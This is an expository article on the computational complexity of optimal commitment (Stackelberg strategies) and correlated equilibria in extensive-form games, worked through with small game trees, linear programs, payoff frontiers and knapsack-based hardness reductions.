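# The complexity of optimal commitment and correlated equilibrium in extensive-form games

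## Game trees, commitment, correlation and what "hard" means

An extensive-form game is a mathematical model in which several players act in sequence, some events are random, and a player may not see everything that happened before their turn. Game theorists draw it as a tree. Play starts at the root, each move follows one branch, and each leaf lists what every player receives if play ends there. Examples include poker, multi-round auctions, and patrols that guard a building against intruders.

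Players can often do better in such a game if they have an extra way to shape what the others expect. One way is commitment, in which a player announces a binding strategy before the others choose theirs. Heinrich von Stackelberg studied it in the 1930s with two firms that choose how much to produce, and found that a firm able to commit gains from doing so. Another way is to use a mediator, a trusted device that draws a set of moves from a known probability distribution and sends each player a private recommendation of which move to make. Robert Aumann based correlated equilibrium on this idea in 1974. For some games, a computer given the tree can very quickly find the best strategy to commit to or the best recommendations to send. For others, the task is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The difficulty depends on the kind of signals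 available, on chance moves and who sees them, and on how much the players can hide from each other.

### The tree and its parts

*On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) takes a job application example from von Stengel and Forges's *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (2008) that shows the parts of a game tree. First, a chance move (a random move with known probabilities) makes the applicant strong or weak with equal probability. The applicant learns which and sends either an eager letter or a generic one. The company reads the letter and accepts or rejects. The tree has one chance node, two nodes for the applicant, four for the company and eight leaves.

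The company has four nodes but cannot tell all of them apart. The two nodes that follow an eager letter, one for a strong applicant and one for a weak applicant, form an information set, which is a group of decision points that the player moving there cannot distinguish. The two nodes that follow a generic letter form another. Every node in an information set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could tell the nodes apart by the actions available. The chance move is private because the company does not see its outcome. If the company also saw the applicant's type, the move would be public.

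A game has perfect recall if no player forgets what they did or saw earlier. The example above would lack it if the company, instead of chance, chose the applicant's type at the root and the information sets stayed the same. The company could then reach the eager-letter information set after choosing either type, and would not remember which it had chosen. All games below have perfect recall unless stated otherwise.

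A plan, or pure strategy, specifies one action at each of a player's information sets. The applicant has two information sets with two actions each, and so four plans: always eager, always generic, eager only if strong, and eager only if weak. The company also has four. A four-by-four payoff table can therefore represent the game, with each cell holding the expected payoffs for one pair of plans. This table is the game's normal form, which most classical algorithms take as input.

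The table can be exponentially larger than the tree. Consider a game in which chance picks one of k questions and a player, having seen the question, answers yes or no. The tree has 1 + k + 2k nodes. The player has k information sets with two actions at each, and a plan fixes an answer to every question, so there are 2ᵏ plans. With 30 questions, the tree has 91 nodes and the player has 1,073,741,824 plans. With 300 questions, the tree has only 901 nodes, but the plans outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. The counts are the same if an opponent, rather than chance, picks the question in plain view.

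In some trees, the number of distinct plans grows slowly. If a player can only stop or continue, k times in a row, most of the 2ᵏ plans differ only in what they prescribe after the player has already stopped, and merging the duplicates leaves k + 1. The exponential growth comes from information sets on different branches, and most games of interest have many of those.

A player's options can be described more compactly with sequences. A sequence is the list of a player's own actions on the way to some point in the tree. Under perfect recall, exactly one sequence leads to each information set, so each action adds one new sequence. A player with k two-way information sets therefore has 2k + 1 sequences, counting the empty one, which makes 61 in the game with 30 questions. A player who acts alone can also randomise compactly, by fixing a probability for the actions at each information set. Harold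 Kuhn proved in 1953 that, with perfect recall, this achieves everything a lottery over whole plans could. It takes k numbers, while the lottery takes 2ᵏ. This compact description does not extend automatically to two players whose moves a mediator correlates, because their joint behaviour is a distribution over pairs of plans and need not split into one part for each player. Much of what follows concerns the cases in which a short description of joint behaviour still exists.

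### Commitment

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains commitment with a two-player game. The row player chooses U or D, the column player chooses L or R, and each cell in the payoff table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In the game tree, the row player moves first and the column player moves second without seeing that choice, so the column player has one information set with two nodes. Whatever the column player does, U gives the row player one unit more than D. The row player therefore plays U, the column player's best response is L, and both get 1. This is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.

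If the row player can commit, she becomes the leader, who announces a binding strategy first, and the column player becomes the follower, who best responds to it. If she commits to D, the follower gets 0 from L and 1 from R, so he picks R and the leader gets 2. A non-binding promise to play D would not work, because she would gain 1 by breaking it. The follower knows this and would stay with L.

She can do better still by committing to a lottery that plays U with probability p. The follower gets p from L and 1 − p from R, so R is a best response as long as p is at most ½. Against R the leader earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which rises with p. At p = 0.49 she gets 2.49. At p = ½ she would get 2.5, but there the follower is indifferent, and if he chose L her payoff would drop to ½. The usual convention is that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, which makes "the best commitment"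 well defined. The convention is harmless in this game, since the leader can get as close to 2.5 as she likes while leaving the follower a strict reason to play R.

The same convention guarantees that in a two-player game the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, because she can commit to her equilibrium strategy, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is already a best response to it.

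The follower must see the probabilities but not the outcome of the lottery. If the leader tossed a coin and announced the result, the follower would answer U with L and D with R, and the leader would average 1.5. Because the follower sees the probabilities, one cannot simply add the commitment to the tree as an opening move and solve from the leaves upwards. That move would have infinitely many branches, one for every value of p. Rounding the probabilities to multiples of 1/N makes the tree finite, but it can still be very large. With 20 actions and probabilities in steps of a tenth, the leader has 20,030,010 lotteries to choose from, and the number grows rapidly with the number of actions.

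Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm avoided this in 2006 by working on the payoff table directly. Their method uses linear programs, problems of maximising a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. It takes each of the follower's actions in turn and solves for the lottery that pays the leader most among those to which this action is a best response. Written out for a follower's action t, where p(s) is the probability of the leader's action s, u₁ is the leader's payoff and u₂ the follower's:

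maximise Σₛ p(s)·u₁(s, t)
subject to Σₛ p(s)·u₂(s, t) ≥ Σₛ p(s)·u₂(s, t′) for every other action t′, with the p(s) non-negative and summing to 1.

In the example, the program for L requires p ≥ ½ and has the value 1, at p = 1. The program for R requires p ≤ ½ and has the value 2.5, so the leader chooses the solution to that program. If no lottery makes an action a best response, the program for that action has no solution and the method skips it. There is one linear program for each of the follower's actions, and each can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The whole procedure therefore takes polynomial time too.

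This method fails on a game tree because a follower with k two-way information sets has 2ᵏ plans, which would require 2ᵏ linear programs, each with a variable for every plan of the leader. A tree also gives the leader choices that a table lacks. She may make a behavioural commitment, fixing probabilities at each of her information sets and sending no signals, or she may also commit to signals that recommend moves to the follower as play proceeds.

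### Correlation

Two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, and each can wait or go. If both wait, each gets 6. If one goes and the other waits, the one who goes gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both go, they collide and get nothing. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other waits, for a total payoff of 9. In the third, each driver waits with probability ⅔, for an expected total of 9⅓.

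A mediator can raise the total by choosing with equal probability among "both wait", "only the first goes" and "only the second goes", and telling each driver only their own part. A driver told to go knows that the other will wait, so going gives 7 and waiting gives 6. A driver told to wait knows only that the other is equally likely to wait or go, so waiting gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Since neither driver gains by disobeying, the distribution is a correlated equilibrium, and each driver's expected payoff is 5. The messages must be private, because a driver who knew that both had been told to wait would go instead.

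The equal split is only one of many correlated equilibria, and the best one for the two drivers together is also easy to find. Give each cell of the payoff table a probability. Obedience then becomes a set of linear inequalities. For the first driver, when told to wait, it is

6·P(both wait) + 2·P(only the second goes) ≥ 7·P(both wait) + 0·P(only the second goes),

which simplifies to 2·P(only the second goes) ≥ P(both wait). Adding the matching condition for the second driver and maximising the total payoff gives probability ½ to "both wait" and ¼ to each of the other two outcomes, for a total of 10.5. So a single linear program suffices, with one variable per cell and one inequality for each action a player might hear and each action they might switch to.

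On a tree the cells are combinations of plans, and their number can again grow exponentially with the size of the tree. The mediator can give each player a whole plan before play starts, or reveal each recommended move only when the player reaches the information set where it applies. A player who knows less when choosing has fewer ways to profit from disobeying, so the timing affects both which distributions are equilibria and how hard the best one is to compute.

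### Finding one equilibrium and finding the best one

The drivers' two distributions illustrate the difference between two problems. The any-equilibrium problem is to find some equilibrium of a given kind. The optimal-equilibrium problem is to find the one that maximises a given objective, such as the total payoff. Theorists usually study the second through the threshold problem, which is to decide whether there is an equilibrium whose objective reaches a given number. For correlated equilibrium in the drivers' game, the answer is yes at 10.4 and no at 10.6. An algorithm that solves the threshold problem quickly can also approximate the best value quickly, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

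For commitment only the optimal version is interesting, since every strategy is something the leader could commit to. For payoff tables with two players, the results that Conitzer and Cheval and colleagues collect come to this:

| Two-player payoff table | Find any | Find the best |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete | NP-complete (threshold form) |
| Correlated equilibrium | polynomial time, one linear program | polynomial time, one linear program |
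| Commitment to a lottery | does not arise | polynomial time, one linear program per follower action |

With three or more players, the threshold problem for Nash equilibrium is even harder. It is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

Every payoff table can be written as a tree of about the same size, in which the players move one after another without seeing each other's moves. A problem that is hard on tables is therefore also hard on trees. A polynomial-time method for tables by itself gives only an exponential-time method for trees, because it has to be run on the tree's full table, which can be exponentially larger than the tree. On tables, finding a correlated equilibrium and finding the best one both take polynomial time. On trees, for several kinds of correlated equilibrium, finding one takes polynomial time but finding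 the best one is NP-hard.

### The complexity classes

The definitions below cover the labels in the table and a few used later. The input is always the game tree, with its payoffs and probabilities written as ordinary numbers.

- P: the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- NP: the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
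- NP-hard: at least as hard as everything in NP, so that a polynomial-time algorithm for one such problem would yield one for every problem in NP.
- NP-complete: NP-hard and also in NP.
- PPAD: search problems that amount to finding another endpoint in a huge network of directed paths, given a compact rule for following the paths and one endpoint to start from.
- PSPACE: the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
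- EXPTIME: the problems that an algorithm can solve in time exponential in a polynomial of the input size.
- FPTAS, a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme: an algorithm that comes within any chosen error ε of the optimum, in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε.

P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME. The problem of finding a Nash equilibrium needs a separate class, PPAD, because an equilibrium always exists and the only difficulty is finding it. If we ask instead whether there is an equilibrium whose payoff meets a given threshold, the answer can be no, and NP becomes the natural yardstick. An NP-hard optimization problem can still have an FPTAS, so a nearly optimal solution may be efficient to compute even when finding an exact optimum is NP-hard.

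Nearly all hardness proofs for games start from a problem already known to be NP-hard, often that of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a logical formula. In that case, the prover turns any formula, in polynomial time, into a game tree in which a commitment or an equilibrium of a certain value exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying choice. A fast algorithm for the game would therefore also solve the logical problem quickly. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that tens of thousands of problems are linked in this way, and either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

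NP-hardness is thus evidence of difficulty only if P differs from NP. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that this question was still open in early December 2026, and most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, according to Basu and Sabin's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026). The other hardness results depend on similar assumptions. A polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-hard problem would also make P equal to NP, and if P equaled NP, the search problems in PPAD would be solvable in polynomial time.

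If P ≠ NP, an NP-hardness proof for a game rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that solves every instance, but it does not settle how far above polynomial the best algorithm must lie. Hardness concerns the worst case, and Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could coexist with software that does well on the instances people care about. The running time also need not be fully exponential. Until October 2026 many researchers assumed that 3-SAT, the standard formula problem in which every clause has three variables, requires exponential time. This assumption is called the exponential-time hypothesis. OpenAI then disproved it with an algorithm that is slower than any polynomial but faster than any true exponential. Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm gives nothing new for NP problems in general, because translating a problem such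 as the travelling salesman into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

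## Commitment when every move is seen and there is no chance

The easiest trees to analyse have two players, no chance moves and perfect information, so both players see every earlier move and each information set holds a single node. Without commitment, one can solve such a game from the leaves upwards. At each node, the mover takes the branch with their highest payoff, given what will happen further down. This method fails with commitment, because the leader can promise moves that she would not choose when the time came, and the follower's earlier choices depend on those promises.

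*Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a game with four decision nodes. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair.

- At s₁ the follower stops, for (0, 2), or continues to s₂.
- At s₂ the follower goes to s₃ or to s₄.
- At s₃ the leader picks (4, 0) or (0, 2).
- At s₄ the leader picks (0, 1) or (1, 3).

Without commitment, the leader picks (4, 0) at s₃ and (1, 3) at s₄. The follower expects this, so it continues at s₁ and goes to s₄, and the leader gets 1.

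In a behavioural commitment, the leader picks (4, 0) with probability p at s₃ and (1, 3) with probability q at s₄. The follower then gets 2 − 2p from going to s₃ and 1 + 2q from going to s₄. He can get 2 by stopping at s₁, so he continues only if one of these amounts is at least 2. For s₃ that requires p = 0, which leaves the leader with 0. For s₄ it requires q ≥ ½, and the leader's payoff, q, is highest at q = 1. Her best behavioural commitment therefore gives her 1, the same as no commitment. An even lottery at s₃ would give payoffs of (2, 1), but the follower would not go there because he can get 2 by stopping at s₁.

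### Signals and threats

If the leader can send signals, she can still use that lottery half of the time. Once the follower has reached s₂ and can no longer stop, she tosses a fair coin and tells him where to go.

If the leader tells the follower to go to s₃, she commits to the even lottery there and to (0, 1) if he goes to s₄. He gets 1 either way. If she tells him to go to s₄, she commits to (1, 3) there and to (4, 0) if he goes to s₃. He gets 3 by obeying and 0 by disobeying. At s₁ he does not yet know which signal he will get, so his expected payoff from continuing is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, the same as from stopping. With ties broken in her favour, the leader gets (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. As in the game with U and D, a slight change to the probabilities would give the follower a strict incentive to obey while barely reducing her payoff.

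The timing of the signal matters, because the follower would stop at s₁ if he already knew that the signal would be s₃. The leader would also gain nothing by giving him a whole plan before play starts. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) shows this for two-player payoff tables in general. In a table, the obedience conditions for each recommendation do not involve the other recommendations, so the leader can always send the one that gives her the highest payoff, and it then carries no information. In the tree, the follower's choice at s₁ depends on his average payoff over both signals. His higher payoff after s₄ makes up for his lower payoff after s₃, so the leader cannot drop either signal.

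Bošanský and colleagues call the best commitment with signals a Stackelberg extensive-form correlated equilibrium, or SEFCE. It is a probability distribution over pairs of plans, one for each player, that maximises the leader's expected payoff subject to a constraint on the follower's incentives. Whenever play reaches a follower node and the leader recommends a move there, the follower must not expect to gain by disobeying, given the moves and signals he has seen so far, even if he also chooses freely at all later nodes. The definition adapts the extensive-form correlated equilibrium of von Stengel and Forges, in which a mediator reveals each recommendation only when a player reaches the information set concerned. Their definition requires both players to be willing to obey, but an SEFCE requires this only of the follower because the leader is committed.

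In the example, the leader punishes disobedience with whatever is worst for the follower, which is always an optimal choice. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* that an obedient follower never triggers the punishment, so it never lowers the leader's payoff, and a harsher threat can only make obedience easier to secure. The threat is believable only because the leader has committed to it. If the follower went to s₄ after being told to go to s₃, the leader would then rather pick (1, 3) than (0, 1).

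The harshest punishment is a minmax strategy, which holds the follower to the lowest payoff the leader can force on him. Write μ(s) for that payoff in the subtree below node s. At a leaf, μ is the follower's payoff. At a leader node it is the smallest μ among the children, and at a follower node it is the largest. One pass up the tree computes μ at every node, giving μ(s₃) = 0, μ(s₄) = 1, μ(s₂) = 1 and μ(s₁) = 2. The obedience condition is that the leader can recommend a move from s to a child w only if play from w gives the follower at least the largest μ among the other children of s. This threshold does not depend on the rest of the leader's strategy.

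### Why the commitment has a short description

A distribution over pairs of plans can be exponentially larger than the tree, so writing one out can take exponential time. Bošanský and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary, because there is always an SEFCE made up of two ordinary behavioural strategies, which assign one probability to each action in the tree. If the follower ever disobeys, play switches to the minmax strategies. The probabilities are how often the leader plays each action at her own nodes and how often she recommends each action at the follower's nodes.

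The proof starts from any SEFCE. For each action a at a node s, it computes the probability that the drawn plans prescribe a, given that they lead to s. Multiplying these probabilities along the path to a leaf gives that leaf's original probability, so both players' expected payoffs stay the same. The proof then replaces everything the original plans prescribed after a disobedient move with minmax play, which by definition gives a disobedient follower no more than he could have obtained before. Since he could not gain by disobeying in the original SEFCE, he still cannot.

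The tree's perfect information also matters. An obedient follower has made every move the leader recommended, so he can infer all his earlier signals from his position in the tree. The leader therefore needs no separate record of what she has told him.

In the four-node game, each player has four plans, so there are 16 pairs of plans. The SEFCE uses three of these pairs, with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½. In the short description, the leader always recommends moving from s₁ to s₂ and recommends moving from s₂ to s₃ half the time. The leader picks (4, 0) half the time at s₃ and always picks (1, 3) at s₄. The description also includes two punishing moves, (4, 0) at s₃ and (0, 1) at s₄.

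### Sets of payoff pairs

The algorithm for finding this strategy goes up the tree once and then down once. On the way up, it computes for each node the set of all payoff pairs that the leader can bring about once play reaches that node. At a leaf, this set is a single point. At a leader node, the leader can mix the branches in any proportions, so the set is the convex hull of the children's sets, meaning all weighted averages of their points.

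At a follower node, the algorithm first removes from each child's set the points that give the follower a payoff below the threshold for that child, because he would refuse to move there. It then takes the convex hull of the remaining points, since the leader can mix the acceptable outcomes by sending different signals. In the example, the corners of the sets are as follows.

| Node | Corners of the set | Follower's minmax payoff |
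|---|---|---|
| s₃ | (4, 0), (0, 2) | 0 |
| s₄ | (0, 1), (1, 3) | 1 |
| s₂ | (2, 1), (0, 2), (0, 1), (1, 3) | 1 |
| s₁ | (1.5, 2), (0, 2), (1, 3) | 2 |

The first two sets, for s₃ and s₄, are line segments. At s₂, the follower can secure 1 by going to s₄, so the algorithm removes the part of the s₃ segment where his payoff is below 1. This moves one end of the segment from (4, 0) to (2, 1). The s₄ segment stays whole, because he can secure only 0 at s₃. The convex hull of the two segments is a quadrilateral, and one of its edges runs from (2, 1) to (1, 3). At s₁, the follower can secure 2 by stopping, so the algorithm removes every point where his payoff is below 2. This cut crosses the edge at its midpoint, (1.5, 2), and no remaining point gives the leader a higher payoff.

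The downward pass turns the winning point into a strategy. It carries a target pair from each node to its children, writing the target as a mixture of at most two points from the children's sets. At s₁ the target (1.5, 2) lies in the set for s₂, so the leader recommends continuing. At s₂ the target is an equal mixture of (2, 1), from the s₃ side, and (1, 3), from the s₄ side, so the leader sends each of the two signals with probability 1/2. At s₃ the target (2, 1) is an equal mixture of (4, 0) and (0, 2). At s₄ the target (1, 3) is the payoff pair of a leaf.

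The leader needs only the upper boundary of each set and the follower's minmax payoff. *Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games* (Ling, Kolter and Fang, 2022) calls this boundary the enforceable payoff frontier. It gives the leader's highest possible payoff for each payoff the follower might receive. The paper also shows that no shorter summary is enough in general. Suppose the follower can leave, which pays him k and the leader −2, or stay. If he stays, the leader can randomize between a leaf that pays her 10 and him −1 and a leaf that pays her −1 and him 1. For every k between −1 and 1, the leader's best payoff is (9 − 11k)/2, so a summary of her node that is correct for every such k must contain the whole line. In a zero-sum game, a single number per node would be enough.

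### Running times

Let S be the number of decision nodes and Z the number of leaves. Bošanský and colleagues' algorithm takes time of order S·Z. A node's frontier never has more corners than there are leaves below the node, because a cut that adds a corner also removes at least one. The frontiers at any one depth of the tree therefore have at most Z corners in total. Merging sorted frontiers takes time proportional to their number of corners, so each level takes time of order Z, and the tree has at most S levels of decision nodes.

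Optimising a behavioural commitment without signals takes longer. Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer's 2010 algorithm takes time of order S·Z². For a binary tree with 1,000 decision nodes, S·Z is about a million and S·Z² about a billion. The extra work arises because, without signals, the leader cannot mix outcomes that lie below different moves of the follower, so the set of available payoff pairs need not be convex. In the example, the pairs available at s₂ form two crossing segments, one from (2, 1) to (0, 2) and the other from (0, 1) to (1, 3), and she cannot use the area between them. The cut at s₁ then leaves (1, 3) as her best point, with the payoff of 1 found earlier. An algorithm has to track such segments separately, and a segment could join any of about Z²/2 pairs of leaves.

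Signals thus raise the leader's payoff and simplify the computation. The correlated optimum is also useful when the leader cannot send signals. It is an upper bound on what the leader can earn from behavioural commitment, since a leader with signals could always send ones that carry no information. Bošanský and colleagues note that solvers use it to find behavioural commitments much faster.

For trees too large to traverse, Ling and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the frontiers. Small errors in a frontier can matter more than small errors in a single value. In one of their examples, the true frontier at a node ends just short of a follower payoff of 1, and the learned one ends exactly at 1. A leader using the learned frontier then promises the follower a payoff that no play below that node can achieve.

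Both running times are for two players. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) lists mixed commitment with three players as NP-hard, and the proof uses a tree in which the players' own moves simulate a chance node.

### Graphs in which paths rejoin

A tree can be a wasteful way to represent a game. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a version of Nim in which two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile. A position is the number of matches left and whose turn it is, so a game with 30 matches has at most 62 positions. But it can be played to the end in 1,346,269 ways, and the tree needs a leaf for each. A directed acyclic graph is more compact because it includes each position only once, even when several paths lead there. No path in the graph returns to a position it has left. An algorithm that takes polynomial time in the size of the tree can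 take exponential time in the size of this graph.

Pure commitment, in which the leader announces a plan without any lotteries, remains easy to compute. Bošanský and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in time of order S(S + Z), faster than Letchford and Conitzer's earlier algorithm by a factor proportional to Z. It makes three passes. The first computes μ for every node. The second computes each node's capacity, which is the smallest final payoff that would make the follower cooperate in reaching that node. The children of a leader node inherit its capacity. Each child of a follower node gets the larger of its parent's capacity and the highest μ among the other children. A node with several incoming paths keeps the smallest capacity it receives, since play needs only one path to reach it. The third pass considers the leaves where the follower's payoff is at least the leaf's capacity and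 picks the one with the highest payoff for the leader.

In the four-node game, s₂, s₃, s₄ and all the leaves below them have capacity 2. Of those leaves, only (0, 2) and (1, 3) give the follower enough, and the leader chooses (1, 3). Rejoining paths cause no trouble here, because a follower who leaves the chosen path and later returns to it ends at the same leaf, and if he stays off it, the leader punishes him.

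This changes when the leader can commit to lotteries. Letchford's dissertation proves that finding the best mixed commitment in a two-player game on an acyclic graph is NP-hard if the leader's move may depend only on the current node. Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček (2021), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games*, attribute the hardness to the nodes where many paths meet. The leader must use the same lottery at such a node whichever path led there, and the choices at different nodes can interact like the variables of a logical formula.

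A game adapted from one in the paper shows how memory can help the leader. The follower can stop, which gives payoffs (0, 5) with the leader's listed first, or continue. If he continues, the leader moves up or down, and both moves lead to the same follower node. There he chooses between two leader nodes. At the first, she picks (3, 4) or (4, 0). At the second, she picks (1, 6) or (0, 0). A leader without memory must give him at least 5 to get him to continue, and only the second node allows that, so her best payoff is 1.

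If the leader may remember whether she moved up or down, she can choose each with equal probability and use her visible move as a signal to the follower. After moving up, she commits to (3, 4) at the first node and (0, 0) at the second, so the follower goes to the first. After moving down, she commits to (4, 0) at the first and (1, 6) at the second, so he goes to the second. He averages 5, which is just enough to keep him from stopping, and she averages 2.

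Aradhye and colleagues state that the best history-dependent commitment on such a graph takes polynomial time to find and needs memory linear in the number of nodes. But their upward pass mixes payoff pairs that follow different moves of the follower, even where the leader has no earlier move that could serve as a signal. On the four-node game, the pass as they describe it returns 1.5, while a leader without signals can get only 1. The procedure therefore seems to compute the correlated optimum, and the complexity of history-dependent commitment without signals looks less settled than their theorem implies.

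In an early version of their paper, Bošanský and colleagues claimed to prove that correlated commitment on graphs is NP-hard. In a later version, they withdrew the theorem in a footnote because of an error and called the question open. Zhang and colleagues describe the positive results in the 2017 journal version as results for trees.

If the signals and the leader's moves may depend on history, the problem without chance moves can be solved in polynomial time. The set of outcomes the leader can bring about from a node does not depend on how play reached that node, so the algorithm computes each node's set only once. Every corner of a set is either a leaf or a point created by a cut. Each arrow out of a follower node causes one cut, and each cut creates at most two new corners, so no set has more corners than the number of leaves plus twice the number of arrows.

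The leader's behaviour at s₂ can depend on the route by which play arrived, but only through the payoff that she has promised the follower. Suppose that play could also reach s₂ by a second route, on which the follower had passed up 2.5 instead of 2. The leader would then have to give him 2.5 at s₂, so she would have to signal s₃ only a quarter of the time and would get 1.25 instead of 1.5.

Zhang and colleagues prove a more general result that also allows chance moves that both players see. On graphs with such moves, the frontiers can have exponentially many corners, so their algorithm never stores a whole frontier. Instead, given a weight for each player's payoff, it finds the frontier point with the highest weighted sum. It computes this point for a node from the points for the node's successors under the same weights. If the result gives the follower less than his threshold, the algorithm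 instead uses the pivotal point, the frontier point where his payoff equals the threshold.

For the move from s₁ to s₂ in the four-node game, the pivotal point is (1.5, 2). If the leader's payoff has more than twice the weight of the follower's, the best point at s₂ is (2, 1), which falls short of the follower's threshold of 2. If it has less than twice the weight, the best point is (1, 3), which meets the threshold. The algorithm closes in on the two-to-one ratio by repeated halving, finds the two neighbouring corners and mixes them. Neighbouring corners can be extremely close together, but Zhang and colleagues prove that polynomially many halvings are always enough. The algorithm searches once for each move at a follower node and saves every answer, so the total time is polynomial in the number of positions, the number of actions and the length of the numbers in the input. It returns the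 strategy as a procedure that computes the next move or signal from the history so far, because a table of all histories could be exponentially large.

The question in the footnote thus has a positive answer when strategies may depend on history. It appears to remain open when the leader's plans must assign one action to each node regardless of the path, a case that neither Zhang and colleagues nor Aradhye and colleagues settle. At a node where several paths join, such a leader may be unable to tell whether the follower got there by obeying. She therefore cannot always punish him for disobeying, and the argument that reduces obedience to a fixed threshold at each node no longer applies.

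## Commitment when both players see the chance moves

Suppose the tree contains chance moves and both players see how each one turns out. Every information set still holds a single node. Letchford and Conitzer proved in 2010 that adding these chance moves makes the best behavioural commitment NP-hard to find, even with two players. If the leader can also send signals, her best commitment can still be found in polynomial time.

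### A knapsack problem turned into a game

The proof starts from the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem that asks for the most valuable selection of items whose total weight stays within a budget. Letchford explains in his dissertation how to turn any instance of it into a game tree. The example below has three items with values 6, 10 and 12, weights 1, 2 and 3, and a budget of 5. All payoffs are divided by the number of items, and the leader's payoff comes first in each pair.

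- The follower stays out, for (0, −5/3), or enters.
- If he enters, chance picks one of the three items with equal probability, and both players see which.
- At an item with value v and weight w, the follower plays L, which ends the game with (v, −w), or R.
- After R, the leader picks (0, −w) or (0, 0).

For each item, the leader earns something only when the follower plays L, which gives him −w. He is willing to play L only if R would also give him −w, so she must commit to (0, −w) with certainty. If she gives (0, 0) any positive probability, he prefers R and she gets nothing from that item. Mixing therefore doesn't help her, and she either includes an item or leaves it out. For the items she leaves out, she commits to (0, 0), which doesn't lower her payoff and makes entering more attractive to him.

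Each included item lowers the follower's payoff by its weight w with probability ⅓, so he enters only if the included weights add up to at most 5. All three items together weigh 6, so the leader cannot include them all. The best selection is items 2 and 3, with weight 5 and value 22, and the leader earns 22/3.

The same construction works for any number of items N and gives a tree with only 5N + 3 nodes. A fast algorithm for behavioural commitment would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly. Since the best commitment in these games uses no lotteries, the proof also covers a leader who can commit only to pure strategies.

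The hardness does not depend on how the follower breaks ties. If he lost w + 1 under the leader's harsher option after R and 5.5/3 by staying out, she could make him strictly prefer every choice she wants him to make, and items 2 and 3 would still be the best selection.

With signals, the leader can include a fraction of an item. At items 1 and 2 she always recommends L and threatens (0, −w). At item 3 she recommends L with probability ⅔, under the same threat, and otherwise recommends R and picks (0, 0). The follower's expected payoff from entering is (−1 − 2 − 2)/3 = −5/3, which is just enough for him to enter, and the leader earns (6 + 10 + 8)/3 = 24/3. This solves the fractional knapsack problem, where items can be cut into pieces. That problem is easy because one can pack items in order of value per unit of weight until the budget runs out.

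The follower must not learn the recommendation for item 3 before he enters. The leader's plan includes all three items two thirds of the time, and a follower who knew in advance that it did would stay out. Zhang and colleagues accordingly note that the problem remains NP-hard if the leader recommends a whole plan before play starts.

Letchford's hardness proof for three players simulates a chance node with a chain of moves. When there are three outcomes, player 2 first stops for (0, ⅔), with the leader's payoff listed first, or continues. The leader then picks (⅓, 1) or continues. Player 2 next stops for (0, ½) or continues, and the leader finally picks (2/9, 1) or (1, 0). The leader gets nothing if player 2 stops, and she prefers (1, 0) to every other ending. To keep him from stopping at his second move, she must pick (2/9, 1) with probability ½ at her last move. To keep him from stopping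 at his first, she must pick (⅓, 1) with probability ⅓ at her first move. The three endings at the leader's moves therefore have probability ⅓ each, as if chance had chosen. Letchford replaces every ending except (1, 0) with a knapsack item, changes the leader's payoffs too little to disturb these probabilities, and has a third player act as the knapsack follower.

### Adding up sets of payoff pairs

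With chance moves, a pair of plans leads to one leaf for each outcome of chance instead of a single leaf, and the expected payoffs are the average over those leaves. The follower averages over all the items when he decides whether to enter, so the leader's commitment at item 1 affects which commitments at item 3 will lead him to make the choice she wants, even though play never reaches both items.

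Without signals, the payoff pairs available at item 3 are the isolated point (12, −3) and the segment from (0, −3) to (0, 0). Only (12, −3) and (0, 0) are useful, so each item offers two options and N items offer 2ᴺ combinations. An algorithm cannot always discard most of these. Suppose that 30 items have weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2²⁹, and that each item's value equals its weight. All 1,073,741,824 selections then have different totals, and none is better than another for both players, although the tree has only 153 nodes. This particular knapsack is easy to solve, but not by listing every combination.

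With signals, the leader can also achieve any mixture of (12, −3) and (0, 0), so the pairs available at item 3 fill a triangle. At the chance node, the algorithm computes the set of all pairs obtained by choosing one point from each branch's set and averaging the points, weighted by the chance probabilities. This is the Minkowski sum of the branches' sets, each scaled by its branch's probability. The Minkowski sum of convex polygons is a convex polygon whose boundary consists of their edges, sorted by slope. The algorithm keeps each polygon's edges sorted, so it can add two polygons in linear time by merging their edge lists.

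In the example, the upper edge of each item's triangle runs from (0, 0) to (v, −w). The leader gains 6 per unit of the follower's loss on item 1, 5 on item 2 and 4 on item 3. After scaling by ⅓, the merged edges give a frontier with these corners:

| Items fully included | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 16/3 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 28/3 | −2 |

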